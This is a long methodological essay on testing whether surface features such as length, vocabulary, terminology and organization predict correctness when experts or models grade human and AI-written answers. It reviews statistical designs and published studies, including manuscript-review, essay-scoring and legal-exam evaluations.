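This procedure may seem usable only where it isn't needed, because graders rely on surface cues when checking is slow or impossible, and they then have no independent verdict to compare a cue with. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts mathematics and software, where checking is often easy, with healthcare and business tasks, where evaluation depends mainly on experts or language-model judges.

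Nobody can directly measure how well a cue predicts correctness without known answers to check it against. The best alternative is to measure it on similar tasks that have checkable answers and apply the result to the tasks that don't. For example, dosing questions that published tables cover could stand in for questions about patients whom no table fits.

This assumes that a cue has the same relation to correctness whether or not anyone can check the answer, provided the answers are alike in everything the panel has recorded, such as topic, difficulty and source. Medical researchers make a related assumption when only some patients receive a definitive examination. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* found 48 statistical methods for correcting the resulting bias and sorted them partly by whether they assume that results are "missing at random". Roughly, this means that among patients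 with the same recorded facts, the examined and the unexamined are equally likely to be ill.

The assumption fails if the panel checks only the answers that graders doubt. Suppose 80 of 100 polished answers are right, and 60 of 100 plain ones. Graders send the panel 25 polished answers, of which 10 are right, and 60 plain ones, of which 30 are right. Among the checked answers, 40% of the polished ones are right and 50% of the plain ones. Polish therefore has positive validity in the full batch but negative validity among the checked answers.

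The remedy is to also check a random sample of the answers that raised no suspicion. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease that used this design. All children with a positive screening result had a full heart scan, and so did a stratified random sample of those with a negative one. At least two members of a blinded expert panel read each scan, with a third to settle disagreements. The researchers then estimated the missing results statistically. Another approach weights each verified case by one divided by its chance of being verified, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, develop methods based on this idea.

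No correction can make up for too few observed errors. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* reports this problem in diagnostic studies. If the random sample of unsuspicious answers contains only two or three wrong ones, we can infer very little from it about the other errors that graders missed.

Random checking doesn't help with tasks that nobody can check, and cues may work differently there. Developers can train a model on correctness only where answers are checkable, so polish could be harmless in those tasks and misleading in the others. A panel can test for this by sorting its checkable tasks by how long they take to check. If a cue's validity changes steadily from the quickest to the slowest, the trend may continue into the tasks that nobody can check. The panel can also pay for full adjudication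 of a few dozen of the hardest answers, which is enough to reveal a large reversal in a cue's validity but not a modest decline.

### Sampling answers

People and models should answer the same questions, because otherwise the human set may contain easier ones. Each question needs several human answers and several from each model. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 attempts from each of ten models on each of 300 mathematics and 198 science questions.

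A cue that predicts correctness for one model may not do so for another. *KAIO* (2025), which tested models on difficult Korean questions, found that GPT-5 produced an average of 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B showed a similar difference, but most of the other models showed no detectable difference. Feng and colleagues found that each model had its own style, and that stylistic features did not correlate consistently with accuracy across models. They recommend estimating correlations within each model first, then looking for patterns that recur across models. Estimating within each model also avoids the problem with mixed batches, where a cue seems valid only because it identifies the better source.

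If 95% of a model's answers are correct, a sample of 200 contains about 10 wrong ones. The difference in average polish between right and wrong answers then has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about .32 standard deviations. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it would be .14. A simulation study, *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), similarly found that the reliability of the AUC, a measure explained below, depended on the number of cases in the smaller group, not on their percentage of the sample as such.

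The panel should therefore include more wrong answers than a random sample would contain. Wrong answers can only be found by checking, and finding 100 at a 5% error rate means checking about 2,000 answers. That is easy with automatic tests but impractical if each check takes a pharmacist an hour. In that case, the panel can use harder questions, or the answers can be screened first with a quicker check. *Back to Basics* (2026), which evaluated AI agents that use websites, had two automatic graders judge 3,759 task attempts. A person then audited 120 of them without seeing either verdict. The sample included extra cases where the graders disagreed, because at least one of them had to be wrong. The audit also uncovered eight tasks with a faulty check or an unnecessary step.

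After sampling this way, the analyst has to reweight the answers. If a batch has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the analyst keeps all the wrong ones and a random 100 of the right ones, each sampled right answer must count nine times. If 40% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones are long, the correlation between length and correctness is −.20 in the unweighted sample but −.12 in the full batch.

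### Coding the cues

Someone has to record each cue by a fixed rule, without knowing whether the answer is correct. "Well organized" is not a usable cue, because two readers will apply it differently and both may be influenced by whether they believe the answer. The pharmacist's panel could begin with these:

| Cue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, including lists and tables but not the question |
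| Vocabulary | Mean word length in letters, or a standard readability formula |
| Organization | Number of headings, and number of discourse units (stretches that do one job, such as giving a reason) |
| Technical terms | Terms from a fixed glossary, per hundred words |
| Substantive check | Whether the stated creatinine clearance is within 5% of a recomputed value: yes, no or not stated |

Technical terms should be measured as a rate because a raw count would mostly measure length again. The panel should write the glossary before anyone sees the verdicts. Otherwise, the panel may list words just because they appear in the correct answers. It should also keep "not stated" separate from "no" in the last row, since leaving out a figure is different from getting it wrong.

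The substantive check has to be separate from the adjudicator's verdict. If the adjudicator rejects an answer only because its clearance is wrong, the check will predict the verdict perfectly because the panel has recorded the same fact twice. The adjudicator has to judge the whole answer, including the final dose.

Programs can count words and headings, but identifying discourse units takes judgment, so two people should code a sample independently. A language model can code the rest if the panel tests it first. Feng and colleagues had a language model label each part of a reasoning trace as making progress or reviewing earlier work, and its labels agreed with people's 90% of the time. Laubrock used a program to measure 34 properties of short German messages, including features that students had named as typical of AI text, such as dashes. A panel could ask its graders what they notice and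 add those features to the list.

### Comparing human and AI answers

The analyst then fits the same regression to both sets. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the usual choice is logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). With one cue and both sets together, it is

log-odds of being correct = a + b·cue + c·AI + d·(cue × AI)

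where AI is 1 for a machine-written answer and 0 for a human one. The slope b describes the cue in human answers, and b + d describes it in AI answers. The coefficient c allows one source to be right more often overall. The interaction, d, is the change in what the cue means, and is the number that the panel wants.

For example, suppose the cue is length, measured in standard deviations of the human answers, with b = 1.0 and d = −0.9. One more standard deviation of length multiplies the odds of being right by e^1.0, or about 2.7, in human answers, and by e^(1.0 − 0.9), or about 1.1, in AI answers. The cue must be measured in the same units in both sets. Each cue gets its own interaction term, and each AI model gets its own slope. The analyst should report a confidence interval for d, because a result that isn't statistically significant may still be compatible with a large change.

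A correlation is riskier than a logistic slope here because it shrinks when nearly all the answers are right. Suppose right answers average one standard deviation higher on a cue than wrong ones, and the cue has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in each group. The correlation then depends heavily on the share of right answers:

| Share of answers that are right | Correlation of cue with correctness | AUC |
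|---|---|---|
| 50% | .45 | .76 |
| 80% | .37 | .76 |
| 90% | .29 | .76 |
| 95% | .21 | .76 |
| 98% | .14 | .76 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more of the cue than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of .5 means that the cue doesn't separate them, and a value below .5 means that wrong answers tend to have more of it. If half of the human answers and 95% of the AI answers are right, the correlation between the cue and correctness is .45 for the human answers and .21 for the AI answers, even though the cue separates right from wrong equally well in both. The logistic slope is also the same in every row. Oversampling wrong answers doesn't change the slope either, as long as the selection depended only on correctness, so the reweighting is mainly for correlations and predicted probabilities.

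If the only change is that AI answers vary less in polish, the slope can stay the same while the AUC still moves toward .5. The panel should report both because the slope shows how strongly a given difference in polish predicts correctness, while the AUC shows how well polish separates correct answers from incorrect ones in this set.

### Within a question and across questions

People and models get difficult questions wrong more often, and these questions also tend to need longer answers. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models failed more often on mathematics problems with longer statements and longer reference solutions. An apparent link between answer length and error can therefore come from the difficulty of the questions.

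Suppose an analyst has ten answers to an easy question and ten to a hard one. On the easy question, nine answers are right and average 310 words, and the wrong one has 210. On the hard question, three answers are right and average 970 words, and the seven wrong ones average 870. Right answers are 100 words longer on average for each question. But across all 20 answers, the right ones average 475 words and the wrong ones about 788, so an analyst who ignored the questions would conclude that long answers are usually wrong.

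A grader can see the question and so already has some idea of how hard it is. The relevant measure is how well length predicts correctness among answers to the same question, because this shows what length adds to what the grader already knows. Measuring this requires several answers to each question from each source.

To isolate the relation between cue and correctness within each question, Feng and colleagues subtracted the question's average cue value and average correctness from those of each answer, then correlated what was left. They dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since these can't show how its right answers differ from its wrong ones. As a check, they fitted a logistic model with a separate baseline for each question. Wherever the correlation was significant, the two methods agreed on its direction. An analyst using such a model should also include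 each question's average cue value as a predictor, because a varying baseline alone may not fully separate the relation within questions from the relation between them.

The results then apply only to questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, which may be a small share for a strong model. Even among these, how well a cue predicts correctness may vary with difficulty. In mathematics, Feng and colleagues found the most consistent correlations on the harder levels. In science, one model showed no significant correlation overall but showed one on the hard graduate questions.

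### How many answers are enough

A standard formula for comparing two correlations uses Fisher's z, which stretches the scale so that chance errors are about the same size everywhere on it:

z = ½·ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n₁ answers in one set and n₂ in the other, the difference between the two z values has a standard error of

√[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

Suppose length has a validity of .45 in human answers and .05 in AI answers. The z values are .485 and .050, so they differ by .435. With 200 answers in each set, the standard error is √(2/197), or .101. The difference is then 4.3 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. With 40 answers in each set, the standard error is .232 and the same difference is only 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of 1.96. A study of that size would fail to detect a true drop this large more than half the time.

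Detecting smaller changes requires far more answers. The table shows how many answers each set needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change from .45 at the usual 5% significance level.

| Validity in AI answers | Answers needed in each set |
|---|---|
| −.18 | 39 |
| .05 | 87 |
| .25 | 302 |
| .35 | 1,107 |

So a panel can detect a collapse or a reversal fairly cheaply, but a modest decline is probably beyond its budget.

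These numbers are minimums because they were calculated as if every answer were independent, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is how strongly those answers resemble each other. If 200 answers come from 50 questions and ρ is .20, they provide about as much information as 125 independent answers. The difference between .45 and .05 is then 3.4 standard errors instead of 4.3. Fisher's formula is also only approximate when correctness is scored as 0 or 1, especially if few answers are wrong. An analyst who expects a close result should simulate the planned study first.

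### Recognizing a bad estimate

If style influences adjudicators' verdicts, surface cues will seem to predict correctness on the answers they judged, but not on answers checked by tests or recomputation. To check for this, the panel can have some adjudicators judge a set of answers in their original form and others judge the same content rewritten plainly. If adjudicators mark the polished versions correct more often, their verdicts are biased by style, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

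The weights of correlated cues swing or change sign when the analyst drops a cue or adds a few answers. Suppose length correlates with correctness at .40, headings do at .30, and the two correlate with each other at .80. In an ordinary regression on both cues, with all variables standardized, length has a weight of .44 and headings a weight of −.06. Answers with more headings are still more often right, but headings add almost nothing once length is known, so the negative weight doesn't mean that headings signal errors. The analyst should report each cue's validity on its own beside its regression weight, and may do better to combine cues that nearly always occur together.

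An omitted cue is harder to notice. Once the graders' scores are available, one sign of it is that C, the agreement that the listed cues miss, is clearly above zero. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, C averaged .03 where experimenters gave judges the cues and .13 where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, as graders do. An omitted cue can also make a listed one look more important than it is. Feng and colleagues suspected that length was standing in for something else, and measured the share of steps in each reasoning trace that belonged to abandoned attempts. That share predicted errors more consistently than length did, in all ten models. Graders usually see only the final answer, but length could stand in for something else there too, such as the number of unsupported claims.

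A regression overfits when it fits accidents of the sample, so its predictability, R_e, drops on new answers. Laubrock's 34 text properties predicted authorship in 300 messages with an R_e of .56, but only .40 on messages that weren't used to fit the regression. Some overfitting is unavoidable, because the expected value of R_e² with k useless cues and n answers is k/(n − 1). With 34 useless cues and 300 messages, R_e would be about .34 by chance. With six useless cues and 200 answers, it would be about .17.

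The usual protection is cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits the regression to the rest and tests it on the part set aside. Each split has to keep all the answers to a question together. Otherwise the regression can learn that answers mentioning a certain drug tend to be right, and then seem to predict correctness when tested on other answers to the same question.

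## What studies show about vocabulary, terminology and organization

Few published studies of vocabulary, terminology and organization independently check whether a text is correct. Most compare its wording with whether expert readers approved of it, using approval as a substitute for correctness. They are still the best evidence on these cues in text written by language models. In the largest study, a cue associated with success in human manuscripts was associated with failure in machine-assisted ones.

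### Complex prose in scientific manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints (manuscripts posted online before peer review) dated from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three repositories that cover the natural sciences, the social sciences and law. To infer which ones a language model had helped to write, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They counted an abstract as LLM-assisted if it resembled the rewrites closely enough.

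They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, turned upside down so that harder text scores higher. The original score is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale. Adding a tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score by 8.5 points, while adding five words per sentence lowers it by only 5. The score therefore depends heavily on long words, whether they are technical terms like "creatinine" or general words like "multifaceted."

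Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of about 264,000 preprints posted since 2023. LLM-assisted manuscripts had more complex writing on average in all three repositories studied. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts without detected LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. The same reversal appeared for syllables per word, participial clauses (such as "suggesting a new mechanism") and promotional language. The main result held after controlling for field and month.

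A preprint may be unpublished only because its authors never submitted it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, using the scores in 28,000 referee reports, and found the same reversal.

The result is large and consistent, but it doesn't show that complex AI answers tend to be wrong. Journals publish some mistaken papers and reject some sound ones, and a preprint posted in spring 2024 had only weeks to be published before the count ended.

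The study also does not show that complex wording caused the failures, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. As an invented example, suppose half of the LLM-assisted manuscripts come from careful teams who had a model tidy a few sentences, and half from authors who had it write nearly everything. In the first group, 30% of manuscripts are complex and 50% reach publication, compared with 70% and 20% in the second. Within each group, complexity makes no difference to publication. Across both groups, however, 29% of the complex manuscripts reach publication, compared with 41% of the plainer ones, because most of the complex manuscripts come from the group that had the model write nearly everything.

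In that batch, complexity would still be a valid negative cue. But if one model wrote every answer in full, there would be no such groups to tell apart, and the cue could stop being valid. The study may also partly compare careful use of language models with careless use, because authors who heavily edit a model's draft tend to escape detection and count as non-users.

The manuscripts also all predate models that reason at length before answering. In most of them, people presumably did the research and the model helped with the wording, whereas in the answers that a panel grades, the model supplies the content too. The mix of authors who use these tools has probably changed as well. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) cites a survey which found that 81% of researchers now use language models somewhere in their work.

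### Whether reviewers caused the reversal

Both of the study's quality measures depend on reviewers. If reviewers have come to dislike the style of language models, they could reject the manuscripts that show it most, and complexity would predict rejection even if the research were equally good. The studies summarized in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found mixed evidence on whether readers penalize suspected AI text.

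Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, tested whether ICLR reviewers had changed what they reward. The study used 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 submissions from 2018 to 2025 and 81,850 machine reviews of submissions from the same years. One family of models wrote all the machine reviews from a single prompt in early 2025, so the same standard applied to every year's papers. If a cue's weight fell in the human reviews but stayed level in the machine reviews, the human reviewers had presumably changed.

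The table shows how many standard deviations the score rises when one cue in the abstract rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Cue | Humans, 2018 | Humans, 2022 | Humans, 2025 | Machine, 2018 | Machine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex general words | +.142 | +.080 | −.015 | +.080 | +.082 |
| Complex technical terms | +.085 | +.059 | −.013 | +.047 | +.018 |
| Variation in sentence length | +.015 | +.033 | +.030 | .000 | −.014 |

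The yearly figures are noisy (the first had already fallen to +.018 in 2020), but the human trend differed significantly from the machine's for both kinds of words. Forty random word lists, analysed the same way, showed no comparable decline. The effect was never large. Moving from a typical abstract to one at the 90th percentile for complex general words was associated with a score increase of .075 standard deviations in 2018–2020 and .002 in 2023–2025. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes a simulated peer review in which writing style likewise had only a modest association with reviewers' recommendations.

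Zheng concludes that reviewers stopped rewarding complex words once anyone could produce them easily. But if complex words had come to mark weaker papers, reviewers who judged the research itself would have given those papers lower scores without changing their view of complex words. A machine rater that didn't detect the weaker research wouldn't have lowered its scores in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by a model gave papers similar ratings and failed to separate good papers from bad. Zheng's machine rater detected some differences in quality, since its scores correlated with the human ones at .245, but it may have missed much of the change. Random word lists can't show which explanation is right, because random words don't mark machine drafting. The result could therefore reflect a change in how much reviewers relied on complex words (cue utilization),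 a change in how well those words indicated quality (cue validity), or both.

The reversal among LLM-assisted papers is also too small to explain the whole decline. Sharma and colleagues detected substantial machine-written text in only 3.31% of papers at the most recent ICLR they studied. Even a coefficient of −.50 in such a small group would lower the overall figure by only about .02. Either reviewers also stopped rewarding complex words in papers written without LLMs, or detectors miss most of the papers a model helped write.

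AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) quotes Mathijs de Vaan, a co-author of the preprint study, as saying that reviewers now face weaker articles that "look really good on the outside". Reviewers' scores don't quite support this. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, human reviewers gave LLM-assisted papers an average of 2.23 for soundness and 2.30 for presentation, compared with 2.59 and 2.61 for other papers. The gap in presentation was almost as wide as the gap in soundness. An AI task force at the management journal Organization Science also judged AI-generated submissions to be worse written than human ones. Editors rejected most of them without sending them to reviewers, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*.

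Presentation marks are not a clean measure of the writing, because a reviewer who thinks little of a paper may mark down everything about it. But they suggest that a high complexity score often indicates heavy prose that readers don't find polished. They also count against a premise of Kostakos (2026), who proposes in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers should mostly disregard prose because its quality is now uniformly high. The reversal gives the pharmacist's panel a reason to distrust dense, ornate answers, but much less information about clear, well-organized ones.

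The positive relation in human writing is also less certain than it looks. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions and found that easier text had a slight advantage up to 2023, while harder text had one in 2024 and 2025. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the preprints, though the study did not separate LLM-assisted papers from the rest. When Zheng repeated their analysis on abstracts instead of full texts, the earlier relation reversed and the later one disappeared, which makes readability of little use to a grader as a cue. The number of authors had a coefficient about ten times as large as any readability index.

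Zheng also found that many abstracts on the conference's website were not the ones reviewers had read. In a sample of 1,800 submissions, authors had since changed 12% of the abstracts from 2018 and 72% of those from 2021. Abstracts of accepted papers had changed more often. A panel that studies its own past grading should save the version of each answer that its graders saw.

### Vocabulary tested against known answers

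*Judging by the Cover* (2026) tests how well six surface features separate right from wrong reference answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Together the features reach an AUC of .715. The AUC falls to .641 without the number of negations, such as "not" and "no", and to .690 without average word length. It rises slightly to .718 without variety of vocabulary, so variety adds nothing to the other five features.

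These are short benchmark answers, and a feature that adds nothing to the other five may still have some validity on its own. But negation is the most useful of the six, probably because the right answer to a question built on a misconception is often a denial. That pattern would not hold for questions about drug doses.

Variety in vocabulary is also hard to measure. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that 43% of the words in model-written papers were distinct, compared with 26% in human-written ones. But the model-written papers were shorter, and the share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer because common words keep recurring. The difference in length therefore explains some of the gap.

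### An essay scorer with fixed weights

The testing organization ETS scores essays for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, with human raters and a program called e-rater. ETS calibrated e-rater on human-written essays. The program measures a fixed set of features in each essay and combines them the same way every time, so its scores aren't affected by fatigue or by suspicion of an essay that reads too smoothly. This makes it a useful model of a grader who applies weights learned from human writing to machine-written text.

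Its two most relevant measures here are "word complexity", which is average word length, and "organization", which is the logarithm of the number of discourse units. "Organization" reflects how many parts an essay has, but not whether they come in a sensible order or support the conclusion. A related measure, "development", is the logarithm of the units' average length. Other measures count errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style.

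In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024), Zhong, Hao and colleagues had each of ten language models write 100 essays of about 500 words on each of two GRE topics, 2,000 in all. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that any came from AI. The table shows five of the models alongside the features of 200 human essays from 2021. Unit counts are converted back from logarithms.

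| Writer | Raters' mean | e-rater's mean | Letters per word | Discourse units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama3-8b | 4.17 | 4.96 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| People | – | – | 5.1 | 8.3 |

For nine of the ten models, e-rater's average score was between .30 and .79 points above the raters' average. For Llama, the weakest model, it was 2.22 points above. If 4 were the pass mark, e-rater would pass 78.5% of Llama's essays and the raters would pass 1.5%.

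Correlations would hide much of this. Across the ten models, the two sets of averages correlate at .90, so e-rater puts the models in nearly the right order. Achievement, r_a, is also a correlation, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Uniform inflation wouldn't matter if a panel only ranked answers, but it could lead a panel to accept answers that aren't good enough to use. A panel that decides which answers are good enough should therefore compare its average scores with the criterion as well as computing r_a.

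Models that used longer words on average also received higher average scores from the raters, with a correlation of .84, or .86 without Llama. Models that divided their essays into more discourse units scored higher too, but that correlation falls from .85 to .42 without Llama, so it depends heavily on one poor model. Bard's essays had the most discourse units on average but scored in the middle.

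As in any mixed batch, these correlations don't show whether longer words would help a rater choose between two essays by the same model.

GPT-4o also divided its text into more and shorter units than people did, typically about 12 units of 44 words each, compared with about 8 units of 73 words. A grader who has learned that more units mean a better-planned essay would therefore favour GPT-4o before reading its arguments.

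A GRE essay has no correct answer, so the raters' scores measure how good experts judge the argument to be. Scoring programs also differ in whether they favour AI text. Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, trained several kinds of scoring program on human essays and applied them to 15,437 human and 3,023 GPT essays. Programs built on pretrained language models scored the GPT essays 10–15% higher on average. Programs that used hand-picked features, as e-rater does, scored the human essays considerably higher. Fixed weights can therefore err in favour of either AI or human text, depending on which features carry the weight and how the AI text differs in them.

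In June 2026, Hao, one of the study's authors, described what ETS had learned in *AI-assisted Writing*: a program that gives grammar and organization the weight they deserved in human essays will inflate the scores of AI essays, which can be grammatical and well organized without being well reasoned. Hao attributes this to a change in the essays, not a flaw in e-rater, and thinks future scoring should give more weight to the use of evidence and to the quality and depth of the argument.

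Hao also writes that AI essays consistently beat human ones on language features. In the 2024 figures, however, people made fewer style errors, such as repeating words, than eight of the ten models, and wrote longer discourse units than every model except Llama.

### Terminology in a legal examination

Technical terms can serve as a surface cue or as part of a substantive check. A grader can count glossary terms without understanding the answer, but must understand it to judge whether each term is the right one. Few studies have marked terminology and accuracy separately in the same expert answers, though real examiners did so in one small study.

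Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership have two hours to write a judgment on a case described to them, and an official jury marks it out of 100, with 90 points for substance and 10 for language. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the exam under the same time limits, after the human candidates had finished. Unlike the candidates, the models could search a database of law and past rulings. The same jury marked the models' work.

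| What the jury marked | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Flow of the reasoning | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Legal terminology | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Style | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |

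All three scored below the pass mark of 50. GPT-4.1 and Claude each earned 7 of the 10 points for language and none of the 30 for legal provisions. The models cited articles that don't exist, or real ones that had no bearing on the case. GPT-4.1 also based its reasoning on a problem that wasn't in the case. Yet the jury gave it 18 of 20 points for construction and said its ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The jury admitted that the judgments had at first seemed legally sound.

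GPT-4.1 and Claude received full marks for vocabulary and style but only 3 of 5 for legal terms, which the jury called limited and imprecise. In grading the terms, the lawyers were already checking some of the content. Counting glossary terms would have missed the imprecision, just as counting pharmacological terms would miss a writer's use of "clearance" to mean "half-life".

Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the three judgments using the jury's criteria and a correct legal analysis. Its language scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude were within a point of the jury's. But it gave all three judgments 28 of 30 for legal provisions, even though the law in them was wrong, and its totals were 88, 90 and 85.

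The study shows that a machine-written judgment can have sound construction and suitable vocabulary yet score zero for its use of the law, and that this can mislead experts on a first reading. It can't establish whether construction and vocabulary predict correct law, because it covers only three judgments. All three scored zero for legal provisions, so there is no variation in that mark to correlate with anything else. The study also gives no marks for human candidates, so it can't show whether good construction and correct law go together in their work.

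### The evidence for each cue

"Approval" in the table means publication, a review score or an essay score. Only the row on vocabulary variety uses correctness as its criterion.

| Cue | Relation in human text | Relation in AI text | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or complex general words | Slightly higher approval in Kusumegi and colleagues and in early ICLR reviews; slightly lower in Jung and colleagues | Lower approval in LLM-assisted manuscripts; higher essay scores when whole models are compared | Moderate for approval, very weak for correctness |
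| Participial clauses and promotional language | Higher approval | Lower approval | Weak to moderate: one large study |
| Variety of vocabulary | Adds nothing to five other surface cues in *Judging by the Cover* | Unknown | Very weak |
| Technical terms | Slightly higher ICLR scores until 2023, then no relation in Zheng's data, which include AI-assisted papers | Middling marks for terms with none for law in two judgments marked for Karp and colleagues | Very weak: three judgments, no human comparison |
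| Organization | Contributes to e-rater's score, which agrees well with human raters on human essays | More units go with higher scores across models, largely because of one weak model; good construction can accompany wrong law | Weak |

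## What studies show about length

Longer student essays tend to get higher marks. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, analysed essays from ASAP, a standard collection of about 13,000 essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10. On one task, 1,783 pupils gave their opinion on whether computers are useful. Essay length correlated at .74 with one rater's scores and .75 with the other's. The two raters' scores correlated at .72, so length predicted a rater's score about as well as the other rater's score did. On a storytelling task, the correlations with length were .62 and .63.

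Kundu and Barbosa doubt that the raters were rewarding length itself. They think better writers got more done in the time allowed, so ability would explain both the length and the quality of their essays. That is plausible, but raters who just liked long essays would produce the same correlation between length and score, and essays have no answer key that could show which explanation is right.

*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether longer answers are more correct, because it used a checklist to score the factual correctness of students' answers separately from their quality. Length correlated at .34 to .39 with ratings of quality but only .11 with factual correctness. The correlation with correctness rose to .16 after adjusting for 17 other properties of the text, perhaps because longer answers covered more items on the checklist. So even in human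 writing, length may be a much weaker sign of correctness than essay marks suggest.

### Reasoning, answer and padding

The "length" of a machine-written answer can mean the length of the model's intermediate reasoning, of its final answer, or of the padding in that answer. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, often thousands of words, and many products hide or summarize this text. The final answer is normally all that a grader sees. Padding is the part of the final answer that an editor could cut without losing information, and the grader has to work out which sentences are padding.

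Long reasoning doesn't have to lead to a long answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared models' answers with reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on lengthened the median answer by 16 words in the smallest model and barely changed its length in the larger ones. A finding about reasoning length therefore may not apply to the 900-word answer the pharmacist has to grade.

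Padding can make up much of an answer. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), experts' reference answers to legal research questions averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320. The benchmark's developers read a set of the answers and attributed most of the extra length to headings, background, and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points. The experts went straight to the ruling and the authorities supporting it.

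### Longer outputs are often wrong

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) called a model's habit of using more words than it needs "verbosity compensation" and compared it to how people hesitate when unsure. They gave 14 models questions from five datasets, keeping only questions whose correct answer had at most three words, and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. They scored each response by the share of the reference answer's words it contained, which should favour longer responses.

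Verbose answers scored 9 to 20 percentage points lower on average, depending on the dataset. Statistical measures of the models' uncertainty were also higher for longer answers. Some verbose answers repeated the question, and others were vague ("It is very large", when asked for the size of a dataset) or listed several possible answers instead of giving one.

The study usefully describes what uncertainty can look like in a model's text, but it provides little evidence about essays. It counted a four-word answer as verbose, and a model that wrote one had already failed to follow an instruction. There were also exceptions. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's verbose answers scored nine points higher than its concise ones on one dataset.

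Later studies looked at reasoning models, mostly on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran small open models repeatedly on six mathematics benchmarks. Longer outputs were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Outputs near the 32,000-token limit were nearly always wrong because the models had run out of room, but the trend also held among complete outputs.

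In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two 1.5-billion-parameter models attempt each problem ten times. The table gives average lengths in tokens, counting the reasoning and the answer together.

| Model and problems | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Correlation of length with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, grade-school | 1,375 | 3,069 | −.53 |
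| DeepScaleR, competition | 2,460 | 6,106 | −.68 |
| R1-Distill, grade-school | 667 | 842 | −.16 |
| R1-Distill, competition | 2,907 | 6,521 | −.72 |

These correlations probably overstate the link between length and error. Su and colleagues stopped every output at about 8,000 tokens, and incorrect outputs on the competition problems averaged over 6,000. Many of those were probably wrong only because the limit cut them off before they were complete.

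Three papers from 2026 also found that wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* examined 43 features of 9,132 mathematics solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and found that the number of tokens was the strongest predictor of error. *MolecularIQ* found that failed chemistry responses were longer for the ten best models it tested. *Beyond Correctness* found the same for models that also process images, comparing right and wrong responses from the same model in the same mode.

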